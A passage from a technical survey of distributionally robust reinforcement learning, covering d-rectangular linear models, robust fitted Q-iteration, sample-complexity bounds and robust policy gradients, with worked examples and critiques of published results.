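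4. The update is therefore r(s,a) + γ Σᵢ φᵢ(s,a) mᵢ = φ(s,a)·(θ + γm).

The result is linear in φ with weights θ + γm, so robust Bellman completeness holds and the term e_class in Mandal and colleagues' bound is zero. Projecting onto the features leaves the exact update unchanged, so it preserves the contraction. The argument holds for every distance D and every policy.

Step 2 also shows that the same factor distributions are worst for every state-action pair. Liu and Xu's definition lets the adversary choose different ones at different pairs, but the adversary gains nothing by doing so.

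Perturbing each state-action pair separately breaks the linearity. For example, suppose the three next states again have values 10, 6 and 0, and the total-variation balls have radius 0.2. Factor 1 has probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and factor 2 always leads to the state with value 6. Action 3 mixes the two factors equally, so its nominal probabilities are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05.

| Action | Features | Nominal mean | Worst case, factors perturbed | Worst case, pairs perturbed |
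|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 7.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | (½, ½) | 6.7 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

A linear function that gives 5.4 and 4.8 to the first two actions must give 5.1 to the third. The d-rectangular adversary can take 0.2 of the probability mass from each factor, so for action 3 it takes 0.1 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one. The (s,a)-rectangular adversary takes the whole 0.2 from the best state. Its dual has one truncation level α per state-action pair, and the worst case becomes nonlinear in φ when α varies across pairs. The d-rectangular dual has only d levels, one per factor.

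The example also shows why *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes d-rectangular sets as less conservative in certain cases. For all the distances in the tabular section, if each distribution in a mixture is within ρ of its nominal factor, the mixture is within ρ of the nominal mixture. The d-rectangular set therefore lies inside the (s,a)-rectangular set of the same radius. For contamination, the two sets allow the same distributions at each state-action pair, and linearity holds with either set.

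### One iteration of robust least-squares value iteration

The learner has to estimate the mᵢ without observing which factor produced a transition. The algorithms below work with episodes of H steps and no discounting, so γ = 1, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no value exceeds H. Each step has its own weights, and n is the number of recorded episodes. Starting from the last step and moving backwards, an iteration at step h takes the value function V already computed for step h+1 and does the following:

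1. For a truncation level α, regress min(V(s′), α) on φ(s,a) over all recorded transitions at step h. The coefficients are z(α) = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ(s,a) min(V(s′), α), where Λ = λI + Σ φ(s,a) φ(s,a)ᵀ and λ is a small regularisation constant.
2. For each coordinate i, set mᵢ to the maximum over α of zᵢ(α) − ρ(α − min V).
3. Add the reward weights to get w = θ + m, and set Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w.
4. Online, add an exploration bonus to Q(s,a). Offline, subtract a penalty of the same form.
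5. Limit Q to the range of possible returns from step h on, and set V(s) to its maximum over actions.

The regression can separate the factors because, for a fixed α, the nominal expectation of min(V, α) is Σᵢ φᵢ(s,a) E_μᵢ[min(V, α)]. The i-th coefficient therefore estimates the truncated mean under factor i, even though all the samples come from mixtures.

In the example, with plenty of data, the coefficients are (7.4, 6.0) at α = 10 and (5.4, 6.0) at α = 6. Subtracting 0.2α gives (5.4, 4.0) and (4.2, 4.8). The first coordinate is largest at α = 10 and the second at α = 6, so m = (5.4, 4.8), as in the table. Maximising after a regression on the pooled samples avoids the single-sample bias, but some optimism remains, and the bonus or penalty must account for it.

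The bonus differs from the ordinary one. For a non-robust linear MDP, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* gives it as β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with β a constant, which measures how well the data determine the value in the direction φ. Liu and Xu use

Γ(s,a) = β Σᵢ φᵢ(s,a) √( (Λ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ ),

which adds up the uncertainties of the separate coordinates, because each coordinate has its own α and therefore its own regression. The difference can be large. Suppose the data contain action 3 a hundred times and nothing else, with λ = 1. The ordinary bonus for action 3 is then 0.10β, but the robust one is still 0.71β and never falls below 0.70β. Repeating action 3 reveals the average of the two factors, while its robust value depends on each of them. Fifty records each of actions 1 and 2 would bring the robust bonus for action 3 down to 0.14β.

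Liu and Xu choose total variation because it keeps the regression target simple. The Q-function is also linear with Kullback–Leibler balls, but the learner must then regress exp(−V/λ), where λ is now the dual variable, and take a logarithm. If all next states have value 10 and λ = 1, the target is 0.000045, and overestimating it by 0.0001 lowers the recovered value from 10 to 8.8. Liu and Xu estimate that the logarithm can amplify errors by a factor of order e^H, which can grow to e^(H²) over an episode. For chi-square sets, the corresponding factors are H and H^H.

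### Online learning and the fail state

An online learner collects its own data by acting in the nominal environment. With total-variation sets, this data may be insufficient for learning a robust policy, however much the learner collects. Suppose every state gives a reward of 1 per step except a state X, which the nominal model never reaches. In X, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The adversary can send a share ρ of the transitions to X, so a robust policy must take the rewarded action there, but the learner can't identify that action from nominal data. Liu, Wang and Xu (2024), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, adapt a tabular example by Lu and colleagues to construct two d-rectangular problems. They prove that any algorithm falls short of the optimal robust value by an average of order ρH in at least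 one of them, however many episodes it runs.

The usual solution is to assume a fail state, where the reward is zero and which the system never leaves. Liu and Xu's examples are a robot that has collapsed and a patient who has died. Since rewards are not negative, no state is worse, so the adversary can send all the probability it moves to the fail state. The learner needs no policy there because actions make no difference. The worst-case value can then be computed from nominal data alone, because the probability moved to the fail state adds nothing to the expected value. The term min V in step 2 is also zero, so there is no need to search all states for the lowest value.

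The dual calculation needs only the weaker condition that the lowest robust value at every step is zero, which Lu and colleagues assume in the tabular case. Even this condition excludes many problems, such as tasks with a penalty at each step until the episode ends, where ending early is the best outcome rather than the worst.

For problems with a fail state, Liu and Xu's algorithm, DR-LSVI-UCB, recomputes its Q-function before each episode, follows the greedy policy for that episode and adds the new transitions to its data. Their main theorem bounds the average shortfall from the optimal robust value by a term of order √(H³/n) plus twice the average total bonus per episode. A user can compute the second term from the recorded data.

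A bound in terms of d and n requires a further assumption about exploration. Let κ be the smallest eigenvalue that the matrix E[φφᵀ] takes under any policy at any step. If κ is positive, the average shortfall is at most of order

dH² / (κ√n),

up to logarithms. Since κ cannot exceed 1/d, the best case is d²H²/√n, compared with d^1.5·H²/√n for the ordinary algorithm. The extra √d comes from running d regressions instead of one.

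A positive κ means that every policy explores all d feature directions at every step. No tabular problem with more than one action satisfies this, because a deterministic policy never takes the other actions. Liu and Xu treat the tabular case separately and do not need the assumption there. For general features, the standard lemma that bounds the sum of ordinary bonuses does not apply to the robust ones, so Liu and colleagues keep the assumption and leave open whether a weaker one would suffice.

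Liu and colleagues improve the rate by giving less weight to transitions whose next value varies a lot. Under total variation with a fail state, the robust values of any two states differ by at most min{1/ρ, H}, so the variances are small when ρ is not. Their algorithm, We-DRIVE-U, has an average shortfall of order

dH · min{1/ρ, H} / √n

for large n and d ≥ H, and they prove that no algorithm can beat this by more than a factor of √H. "Large" is meant seriously here. The full bound contains another term, d¹⁵H¹³/n, and with d = 4, H = 3 and ρ = 0.3 this term dominates until n reaches about 10²⁷, ignoring constants and logarithms. A more practical advantage is that We-DRIVE-U recomputes its policy only when a determinant measuring the accumulated data has doubled at some step. The number of policy changes then grows with the logarithm of n.

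### Offline learning and coverage

An offline learner receives n recorded episodes and cannot collect more. It subtracts the penalty to lower its value estimates for actions with little support in the data. Wang, Shi and Chi (2024) analyse this version, which they call DROP, for total-variation sets in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*. DROP does not need a fail state, so it keeps the min V term, and it estimates the reward weights in a separate regression. Before the backward pass, it subsamples the data so that different steps use statistically independent transitions.

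The result depends on how well the data cover the features. Under full coverage, κ now refers only to the policy that collected the data, and DROP reaches an error of ε with on the order of dH⁴/(κε²) episodes. Under partial coverage, the data have to determine only the features that the optimal robust policy uses, under any kernel in the set. A coefficient C ≥ 1 measures how far they fall short of this, and the required number of episodes is of order

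C d² H⁴ / ε².

P²MPO, the earlier method from *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, needed d⁴ and a somewhat different coefficient. Wang and colleagues calculate that DROP saves at least a factor of d. Liu and Xu also point out that P²MPO is computationally intractable because it requires exact optimisation over whole classes of models and value functions.

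| Method | Data | Coverage condition | Error after n episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR-LSVI-UCB (Liu and Xu) | Online | Every policy covers all features | dH² / (κ√n) |
| We-DRIVE-U (Liu and colleagues) | Online | The same, with κ of order 1/d | dH · min{1/ρ, H} / √n, for very large n |
| DROP (Wang and colleagues) | Offline | Data cover all features | H² √(d/(κn)) |
| DROP (Wang and colleagues) | Offline | Data cover the optimal policy's features | dH² √(C/n) |

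More expert behaviour in the data does not always make C smaller, although Wang and colleagues describe it that way. If the optimal policy always takes action 3 from the example, data from that policy leave C infinite because they never separate the two factors. The offline learner would need some records of actions with a different mixture of the factors, even if those actions are worse.

Both offline bounds also have a hidden dependence on the number of states. They hold only if n exceeds a multiple of 1/d_min, where d_min is the smallest positive probability with which the data-collecting policy visits any state-action pair at a given step. If the visits spread over a million states, d_min is at most one in a million, and the bounds require millions of episodes regardless of d.

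The constants are also large. With d = 4, H = 3 and C = 1, the bound for partial coverage drops below 3, the largest possible error, only after about 30 million episodes. These bounds are useful for comparing how methods scale but of little use for estimating how much data a particular application needs.

Wang and colleagues also give a variance-weighted version, DROP-V, with a tighter bound. It requires full coverage and √d ≥ H.

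### Keeping the policy close to a reference

All these algorithms act greedily, so they must find the best action in every state they visit, which is hard when actions are continuous. Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, replace the greedy step by a softmax. They subtract from the reward at each step a cost (1/η)·KL(π‖π_ref), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and π_ref is a fixed reference policy, for instance one already known to be safe. The best policy then has a closed form:

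π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(ηQ(s,a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a uniform reference and two actions worth 5.4 and 4.8, the better one gets a probability of 65% at η = 1 and 99.8% at η = 10.

The penalty changes how V is computed from Q but leaves the step from V to Q the same, so the derivation of linearity, which holds for any V, still applies. The algorithm, DR-RPO, uses the same regression, dual step, bonus and fail state as DR-LSVI-UCB, and computes V as the policy's average Q minus the penalty.

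Gu and colleagues also study a variant without an uncertainty set, in which the adversary may choose any factor distributions but incurs a penalty of σ per unit of total variation. Its dual form is E_μᵢ[min(V, σ)]. Because the truncation level σ is fixed in advance, one regression replaces the d maximisations.

Their theorem bounds the average shortfall relative to the best regularised policy by a term of order d²H²/(κ√n), under the same exploration assumption as before. They summarise this as d²H²/√n for κ of order 1/d, the same as for DR-LSVI-UCB, but substituting that κ into the theorem's bound gives d³H²/√n. Liu and Xu's corresponding bound has d where this one has d², so one of the two statements probably contains an error. With a uniform reference over 16 actions, H = 3 and η = 100, regularisation lowers the total reward by at most 0.08, which is small.

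Gu and colleagues run their experiments in a five-state environment from Liu and Xu, with 16 actions and three steps. The first action sets the probability, between 0 and 0.6, of a shortcut to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the test environment, the shortcut leads to the fail state with probability q. With the published parameters, using the shortcut as much as possible gives a total reward of about 1.78 − 1.2q, and avoiding it gives 1.44, so the best first action changes at q = 0.28.

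After 100 training episodes, DR-RPO performed better than three non-robust methods at high q, and it roughly matched or slightly outperformed DR-LSVI-UCB. Larger η improved the results. Liu and Xu had also found that the robust learner performs worse than the ordinary one under small shifts but clearly better under moderate and large ones.

These results support the method only under favourable conditions. In Liu and Xu's version, the robust learner had a nonzero radius (0.5) only for the shortcut's factor at the first step, which is where the test changes the environment. The environment also violates the exploration assumption, since every episode starts in one state that uses only two of the four features. The algorithms learned anyway, which suggests that the assumption is stronger than necessary. With 16 actions a greedy step is easy, so the experiments do not test the softmax's intended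 advantage in large action spaces.

### Which changes the set describes

A d-rectangular set describes changes in the factors. Suppose a robot carries objects, and the two factors are the distributions of outcomes after a secure grip and after a slipping one. The features give the probability of each kind of grip for every object and grip force. If an ageing motor makes the robot drop even securely held objects, the factor for the secure grip changes, and the probability of dropping each object rises in proportion to the probability of gripping it securely. The set contains this change if ρ is large enough.

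If one object becomes oily, its grip probabilities change. These probabilities are features, which the adversary cannot alter, so the uncertainty set can cover the new behaviour only indirectly. To cover a rise in the chance of slipping from 10% to 20%, the set must let the secure factor produce the outcomes of a slipping grip in 11% of cases, and it must allow this for all objects. Protecting against a change in one object therefore makes the policy too cautious with the others. With a smaller radius, the robust value does not cover the change.

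*Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Liu and Xu, 2025) puts the uncertainty in the weights instead. The designer knows d possible next-state distributions for each state-action pair, and the nominal kernel mixes them with unknown weights. The adversary may change the weights within a ball. With three next states and two known distributions, the uncertainty set at one pair is a line segment, while a total-variation ball that contains it is a two-dimensional region that includes distributions no reweighting can produce. The paper also constructs a case in which any d-rectangular set that covers the reweighted kernels must be larger than the set of those kernels. In general, neither the linear mixture model nor the d-rectangular model includes the other, and knowing d complete distributions for every pair is a strong requirement.

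All the theorems above also require the designer to supply features that are exactly right. This is hard even in a simple case such as the American put option, the second test problem in both Liu and Xu's paper and Gu and colleagues' paper. The price moves from s to 1.02s or 0.98s, so every price has its own pair of possible successors, and no finite list of factors can reproduce them all. The experiments use bumps centred on a grid of prices, a sensible approximation that the theory doesn't cover. On this problem, DR-RPO was again more robust than the ordinary algorithm and matched DR-LSVI-UCB under large shifts.

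Adding a redundant feature can change the correct answer in the robust problem, whereas in ordinary linear learning it only increases the amount of data needed. For example, giving action 3 in the table its own feature leaves the nominal model unchanged but lowers the action's robust value from 5.1 to 4.7, because the adversary can now perturb that action separately. Choosing features therefore also means choosing which changes the policy should withstand, and the designer cannot make that choice from nominal data alone.

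The adversary's kernel does not always have to be linear in the features. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) studies games between several learners in which only the nominal kernel is linear. Each learner has its own features, so the data requirement does not grow exponentially with the number of learners. With a simulator, their method finds an approximate equilibrium from on the order of H⁹d³/ε⁴ samples.

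Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, say the linear model strongly restricts where such methods apply. They note that robust values may have no low-dimensional form even when the nominal values do. Action 3 is a small example, since two features describe its nominal value exactly but not its worst-case value when the adversary perturbs each pair separately.

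## Neural and other general value functions

A neural network can represent robust values that are not linear in any known features, but the learner still has to find the worst case for every state-action pair. In the dual form for total variation, this means finding the best truncation level α at each pair, and a large problem has too many pairs to solve for each one separately. The usual solution is to learn α as a second function of the state and action. Mandal and colleagues took this approach for chi-square sets with linear functions and, in their pendulum experiment, with neural networks. The total-variation version came earlier and needs only one extra function.

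### The dual variable as a function

With a fail state, as in the online linear methods, the min V term in the total-variation dual is zero, and the worst-case expectation at a pair (s,a) is

max over α ≥ 0 of { E_P₀[min(V(s′), α)] − ρα }.

Now replace α by a function g(s,a) and average the expression over the pairs in the data:

E[ min(V(s′), g(s,a)) − ρ·g(s,a) ].

Maximising this average over all functions g solves the problem at every pair with a single optimisation, because the value of g at one pair does not affect the terms for other pairs. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced this step for robust learning. It minimises the average of (g − V)₊ − (1−ρ)g, which is the same expression with its sign reversed.

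The best g has a simple meaning. Raising α slightly increases E_P₀[min(V, α)] in proportion to the probability that V exceeds α, and costs ρ. The best α is therefore the level that V exceeds with probability ρ, in other words the (1−ρ)-quantile of the next state's value. Apart from a term that does not contain g, the loss is the standard one for quantile regression. (Expectile networks use a squared version of it.)

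In the running example (values 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1), the 0.8-quantile for ρ = 0.2 is 10. With g = 10, the three possible samples give 8, 4 and −2, and their probability-weighted average is the worst case, 5.4. A regression on many samples therefore gives the right answer, even though no single sample does.

A function class that is too restrictive can make the worst-case estimate too low. Suppose this action and the safe action appear equally often in the data, and the safe action always leads to the state with value 6. If g has to be the same for both actions, the best constant is 10. The worst-case estimate is then still correct for the first action, but it is 4.0 instead of 4.8 for the safe action. As with the chi-square dual, an imperfect g can make the estimate too low but never too high.

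A function class that is too flexible causes the opposite error. With continuous states, most state-action pairs appear in the data only once, so a large network could memorise g(s,a) = V(s′) for every recorded transition. The estimate is then (1−ρ)V(s′), the biased single-sample estimate (5.92 on average in the example). The dual function is useful only if it averages over similar pairs.

### Robust fitted Q-iteration

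Panaganti and colleagues use this to build an offline algorithm, robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI). It takes n recorded transitions (s, a, r, s′) from the nominal model, a class F of possible Q-functions, and a class G of possible dual functions.

1. Start with Q = 0.
2. Hold Q fixed and set V(s′) = max over a′ of Q(s′,a′). Choose the g in G that maximises the average of min(V(s′), g(s,a)) − ρ·g(s,a) over the data.
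3. Give each transition the target r + γ[ min(V(s′), g(s,a)) − ρ·g(s,a) ].
4. Fit a new Q from F to these targets by least squares, and return to step 2.
5. After k rounds, output the policy that takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) in each state.

Ordinary fitted Q-iteration (FQI) runs the same loop but skips step 2 and uses r + γV(s′) as the target. An actor-critic method can also train its critic on the robust target.

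### What the guarantee assumes

Besides the fail state, the guarantee for RFQI rests on three assumptions.

The first condition is coverage, which requires that the share of time any policy spends at a state-action pair be at most √C times that pair's share of the data. This is a strong condition because it applies even to bad policies, but it only has to hold under the nominal model, P₀. The nominal model is enough because the adversary moves probability to the fail state, whose value is known. No other transition becomes more likely than it is under P₀, so errors at other states count no more than they do under P₀. This lets RFQI tolerate a large radius, and it is also why Tamar and colleagues exempted terminal states from their condition.

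The second assumption, robust Bellman completeness, requires that for every f in F, the class contains a function whose mean squared distance from the robust update Tf is at most ε_c. A d-rectangular linear model satisfies this with ε_c = 0, but the condition cannot practically be checked for a neural network. Enlarging the network does not necessarily reduce ε_c, because a larger class also has more updates to represent.

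The third is dual realisability, which requires that for every f in F, the best g in G comes within ε_dual of the best possible dual function on average. In the example with a constant g, ε_dual is at least 0.4.

Errors accumulate in two stages. The error of Q after a round is at most γ times the previous error, plus √C times the errors of the two fits in that round. Over many rounds this multiplies the fitting errors by 1/(1−γ). Acting greedily on an inaccurate Q multiplies them by a further factor of order 1/(1−γ). With probability at least 1−2δ, the final policy falls short of the optimal robust value by at most

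γᵏ/(1−γ)² + √C·(√(6ε_c) + γε_dual)/(1−γ)² + (16/(ρ(1−γ)³))·√( 18C·log(2|F||G|/δ)/n ).

Here |F| and |G| are the numbers of functions in the two classes. For infinite classes, a covering number takes their place.

The experiments below use γ = 0.99, so no return can exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A dual error of 0.01 can add 99√C to the bound. At ρ = 0.5, even if C and the logarithm were both 1, the last term would fall below 100 only after nearly 2 trillion transitions, and the experiments used at most a million.

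The 1/ρ factor in the last term of the bound is an artefact of letting g range up to 2/(ρ(1−γ)). It makes the term grow without limit as ρ approaches zero, although the problem then becomes ordinary offline learning. A quantile of V cannot exceed the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ), and capping g there removes the factor.

The proof also has two gaps, which stronger completeness and coverage assumptions would close. Completeness is stated for the exact update Tf, but the proof applies the same ε_c to the update computed with the estimated g, which is what step 4 fits. Coverage is assumed for a policy's discounted average over time, but the proof needs it at each time step.

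### From the theorem to the networks

The version of RFQI in the experiments extends batch-constrained Q-learning, an offline method that restricts the policy to actions similar to those in the data. It differs from the analysed algorithm at almost every step:

| Step | In the theorem | In the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Dual function | Best function in G for the current Q | Gradient training on a batch of 1,000 transitions |
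| Q-function | Exact least-squares fit to all the data | Gradient training on the same batch |
| Next-state value | Maximum over all actions | Maximum over a sample of generated actions, from a mixture of two slowly updated Q-networks |
| Data | Independent draws | Transitions collected by running a partly random policy |
| Final policy | Greedy over all actions | Best of a sample of generated actions |

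Neither loss is convex in the network parameters, so gradient training may not reach the best function in the class. This is less harmful for the dual network, because any g that does not depend on the sampled next state gives a target that is, on average, no higher than the correct robust one. A dual network that lags behind the Q-network therefore makes the targets too conservative. Errors in the Q-network can go in either direction, and taking a maximum over actions tends to select the overestimates.

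### The 2022 control experiments

Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on three simulated control tasks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Half-Cheetah (a two-legged runner). They trained RFQI and the non-robust FQI on the same data from the unmodified simulator, then tested both while changing one physical parameter at a time.

| Task and change | FQI score | RFQI score |
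|---|---|---|
| Hopper, foot-joint stiffness 15 instead of 0 | about 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, joint damping changed by 30% | about 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Half-Cheetah, joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | 4,300 | about 5,500 |

On CartPole, RFQI scored 75% higher than FQI when actions had a 40% chance of being disturbed. It performed about as well there as soft-robust DQN, an online method that has to collect data from several models. RFQI had no clear advantage under changes to Hopper's actuator range or thigh-joint stiffness, or to Half-Cheetah's joint damping or friction. Panaganti and colleagues suspect that the data were not representative with respect to those parameters.

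They chose the radius from values between 0.2 and 0.6, settling on 0.5 for CartPole and Hopper and 0.3 for Half-Cheetah. They do not say which environments they used to choose it. If they used the modified ones, RFQI had an advantage, since FQI has no radius to tune.

A bigger problem for interpreting the results is that these simulators are deterministic, so the state and action fix the next state. Making a joint stiffer changes that next state, which puts the original and changed transition distributions at a total-variation distance of 1, outside any uncertainty set of radius 0.5. Of the tests above, only the disturbed actions on CartPole fall within the uncertainty set. RFQI's guarantee therefore does not explain any robustness it shows to stiffer joints.

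Determinism also makes the exact robust target very simple. The quantile of a single possible value is that value, so the target is

r + γ(1−ρ)V(s′),

which is the ordinary target with a lower discount. At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5 the effective discount is 0.495, and a reward ten steps ahead has less than a thousandth of the weight of an immediate one. The exact robust policy for these tasks is therefore simply a very short-sighted one. It may still score well because the method keeps it close to the recorded actions, which came from trained policies. FQI ran with the full discount of 0.99, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the dual network from that of a shorter horizon. Running FQI with a discount of 0.495 would be a cheap and informative control.

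Newer experiments use similar targets in larger systems. In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) train teams of agents that share one reward but act on their own observations. A network learns the team's Q-function and splits it into one per agent, so each agent can pick its own best action. Qu and colleagues show by a counterexample that this fails if every agent assumes its own worst case, because the individually best actions may no longer form the best joint action. They therefore use the team's worst-case model for all agents.

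On a simulated heating and cooling task and a StarCraft game, robust teams trained with contamination and total-variation targets did better than non-robust teams and a recent robust method when conditions differed from training. The contamination target again multiplies the discount by 1−ρ, this time for any transition probabilities, so the same control would be useful here.

### Online learning with general function classes

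An online learner has no dataset whose coverage it could assume. It has to find the informative states itself, and with a general function class it cannot use the linear methods' exploration bonus, which depends on features. Ghosh and colleagues explore by keeping a set of candidate Q-functions instead. Their algorithm, RFL-φ, works with episodes of H steps without discounting:

1. Start with all functions in the class F as candidates.
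2. Before each episode, pick the candidate that predicts the highest return from the initial state, and follow its greedy policy in the nominal environment.
3. Add the observed transitions to the data.
4. For every candidate, fit a dual function and compute the squared error between the candidate and its robust targets. Keep the candidates whose error is within a tolerance of the best achievable one, and return to step 2.

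This approach is optimistic. If the highest prediction is right, the learner is already following an optimal policy. If it is too high, the candidate must be inconsistent with its own robust update at some step, and the new data help rule it out.

The number of episodes this takes depends on how often the learner can be surprised. Let ξ be a candidate's robust Bellman error at some step, meaning the difference between the candidate and its robust update. Let μ₁, …, μ_m be the distributions of state-action pairs that earlier policies visited at that step. A new distribution μ is ε-dependent on them if every candidate satisfies

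|E_μ[ξ]| ≤ ε + √( Σᵢ (E_μᵢ[ξ])² ).

In that case, a candidate with small average errors on the earlier distributions also has a small average error on the new one. The robust Bellman–Eluder dimension D is the length of the longest sequence of distributions in which each is independent of those before it. D is at most on the order of the number of state-action pairs for a table, and about d, up to logarithmic factors, for a d-rectangular linear model.

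This dimension replaces offline coverage. The learner does not need data from everywhere if errors in one place reveal errors elsewhere. Completeness and dual realisability are still necessary, and total-variation sets also require fail states.

Ghosh and colleagues state that the total shortfall over n episodes is at most of order

H·B·√(Dn) + ε_dual,

with logarithms of |F| and |G| left out. B bounds the size of the dual loss and equals H·min{H, 1/ρ} for total variation, H(1+√ρ) for chi-square and Hρ for Kullback–Leibler sets. For a d-rectangular linear model with total variation, the average shortfall is dH²·min{H, 1/ρ}/√n. This is H times the leading term for We-DRIVE-U, but it does not require every policy to cover all features.

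This theorem may not hold as stated. The robust value of a policy depends on the states visited under the worst-case kernel, but the proof uses the states visited under the nominal kernel instead, without justifying the replacement. Earlier tabular work assumed a bound on how much the two visit frequencies can differ, and the new theorem has no such factor. With total variation and a fail state, the worst-case kernel visits every state except the fail state at most as often as the nominal kernel does, so the replacement would be valid for absolute errors. But the dimension D controls average errors, in which positive and negative errors can cancel.

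The Kullback–Leibler bound cannot be right at small radii, because it approaches zero as ρ does, and ordinary learning, the case ρ = 0, still takes data. The paper's own comparison table lists a tabular lower bound that scales as 1/ρ² and grows as the smallest transition probability shrinks. Rarer transitions should require more data. If a state has a nominal probability of one in a million, a Kullback–Leibler adversary with radius 0.2 can raise that probability to about 2%, so the policy's behaviour there matters, but the learner needs around a million visits to the preceding state-action pair to see the state even once.

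The dual error is also larger than the theorem suggests. The supporting lemma gives an error of ε_dual per step in each episode, which adds up to nH·ε_dual. The average shortfall therefore includes a term H·ε_dual that more data do not reduce.

No one can list all the candidate networks, so the CartPole experiments use a different algorithm. It explores by taking random actions with a probability that falls from 100% to 5%. Its dual step is also different. As printed, it trains g to bring

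(g(s,a) − V(s′))₊ − (1−ρ)g(s,a)

as close to zero as possible, where the theory would minimise the average of this expression. The algorithm then adds the expression to V(s′) to form the target. When the training succeeds, the added term is zero and the target is r + γV(s′), the ordinary one. A slack setting allows the term to differ from zero by up to 0.5 in some of the tests, which is little compared with CartPole returns of up to 500.

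The reported gains are nevertheless large. With the pole between a quarter and twice its normal length, the robust learner stayed near the maximum score of 500, while the best non-robust method scored between about 330 and 480. With the push force reduced by 40% to 80%, the robust learner scored roughly 150 to 400, while the standard deep Q-network stayed below about 260. These scores are averages over three training runs. Ghosh and colleagues say they chose the radius by performance in the unmodified environment, but that rule would give one radius for all tests, and they used different ones. Unless the code differs from the printed algorithm, the experiments provide little evidence about the dual method.

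*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to games between several learners. Its regret bound depends on a "robust multi-agent decoupling coefficient" instead of the numbers of states and joint actions.

### A pessimistic agent instead of a dual function

The dual function requires no search for bad next states because it assumes that the worst one is known. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang and Hong, 2023) instead trains a second agent to search for them.

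They start from the contamination set, but consider it unrealistic that the adversary can send the system to any state. A gust of wind can push a drone to a nearby position but not to the other end of the map. Their "adjacent" set therefore allows only neighbours of the current state s, which are the states that at least one action can reach from s in one step under the nominal model. Hwang and Hong minimise cost, but in terms of reward the robust update is

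r(s,a) + γ(1−ρ)·E_P₀[V(s′)] + γρ · min over neighbours s′ of V(s′).

If the lowest value among the neighbours is 6 and the lowest value over all states is 0, the worst-case expectation at ρ = 0.2 is 1.2 higher with the adjacent set than with the full contamination set. The adjacent set includes every environment in which the system carries out a different action from the chosen one with probability at most ρ. It does not include events that no action can cause in the simulator.

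Hwang and Hong prove that this update is a contraction. They also give a finite-time error bound for a tabular algorithm, ARQ-Learning, which converges as fast as ordinary Q-learning. With continuous states, however, the learner cannot check every neighbour to find the minimum. The second agent, which they call pessimistic, does this search. It learns from samples of the training environment, alongside the agent that learns the robust policy. This is feasible because every neighbour is by definition the result of some action, so the search over next states can become a search over actions, for which reinforcement learning already has methods.

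Hwang and Hong's pessimistic agent estimates the minimum in the robust update. Adversarial training also uses two agents, but its second agent disturbs the simulation so that the first learns to cope.

The two approaches optimise opposite sides of the same problem. The dual function maximises over a number, so poor training makes the robust value too low. The pessimistic agent minimises over next states, so if it misses the worst neighbour, the robust value is too high and the policy is less robust than it appears. Random transitions make this more likely. In the running example, the worst neighbour has value 0, but an agent that ranks actions by their average outcome would choose the safe action and give a value of 6. At ρ = 0.2, this raises the first action's estimate from 5.92 to 7.12, close to the nominal 7.4. The advantage of the pessimistic agent is that it needs no fail state and can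 learn from the data how bad the nearby outcomes are.

Hwang and Hong combine the pessimistic agent with standard deep methods, DQN for discrete actions and DDPG for continuous ones. They report higher rewards than non-robust methods and earlier robust ones when the test environment differs from the training one. Their finite-time bound covers only the tabular algorithm without the second agent, so it does not show how close the pessimistic agent comes to the true minimum.

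## The gradient of worst-case return

An ordinary policy gradient method changes the policy's parameters θ, such as neural network weights, in the direction that raises the expected return. A robust method has to raise the lowest expected return over the uncertainty set, so it needs the gradient of a minimum.

### The ordinary gradient at the worst model

Suppose the first state comes from a fixed distribution ν, and let J(θ, P) be the expected discounted return of the policy under the kernel P. The policy gradient theorem gives

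∇J(θ, P) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a).

Here d(s) is the state occupancy, the expected discounted number of visits to s. It sums to 1/(1−γ) over all states. The inner sum is the gain from shifting probability towards better actions in state s, and d(s) weights that gain. The occupancy also depends on θ, but its derivative does not appear in the gradient. A learner can therefore run the policy, estimate Q, and average the inner sum over the states it visits.

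The robust return is J(θ) = min over P in U of J(θ, P). Let P\* be the worst kernel for the current θ. After a small change h in the parameters, P\* is still available to the adversary, so

J(θ+h) ≤ J(θ+h, P\*),

with equality at h = 0. The robust return lies below the smooth function J(·, P\*) and touches it at θ. If the robust return has a gradient there, the two slopes must agree, because otherwise it would rise above the smooth function on one side. The gradient of the robust return is therefore the ordinary policy gradient at P\*. It exists whenever the worst kernel is unique, under mild continuity conditions.

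Both d and Q must be computed under P\*. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, criticise a 2020 paper by Russel and colleagues for using the ordinary Q-function here. They attribute the mistake to ignoring the worst kernel's dependence on the policy. When the worst kernel is unique, that dependence has no first-order effect, so the error comes from using the wrong Q-function, not from omitting the derivative of P\*.

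### Kinks where the worst model changes

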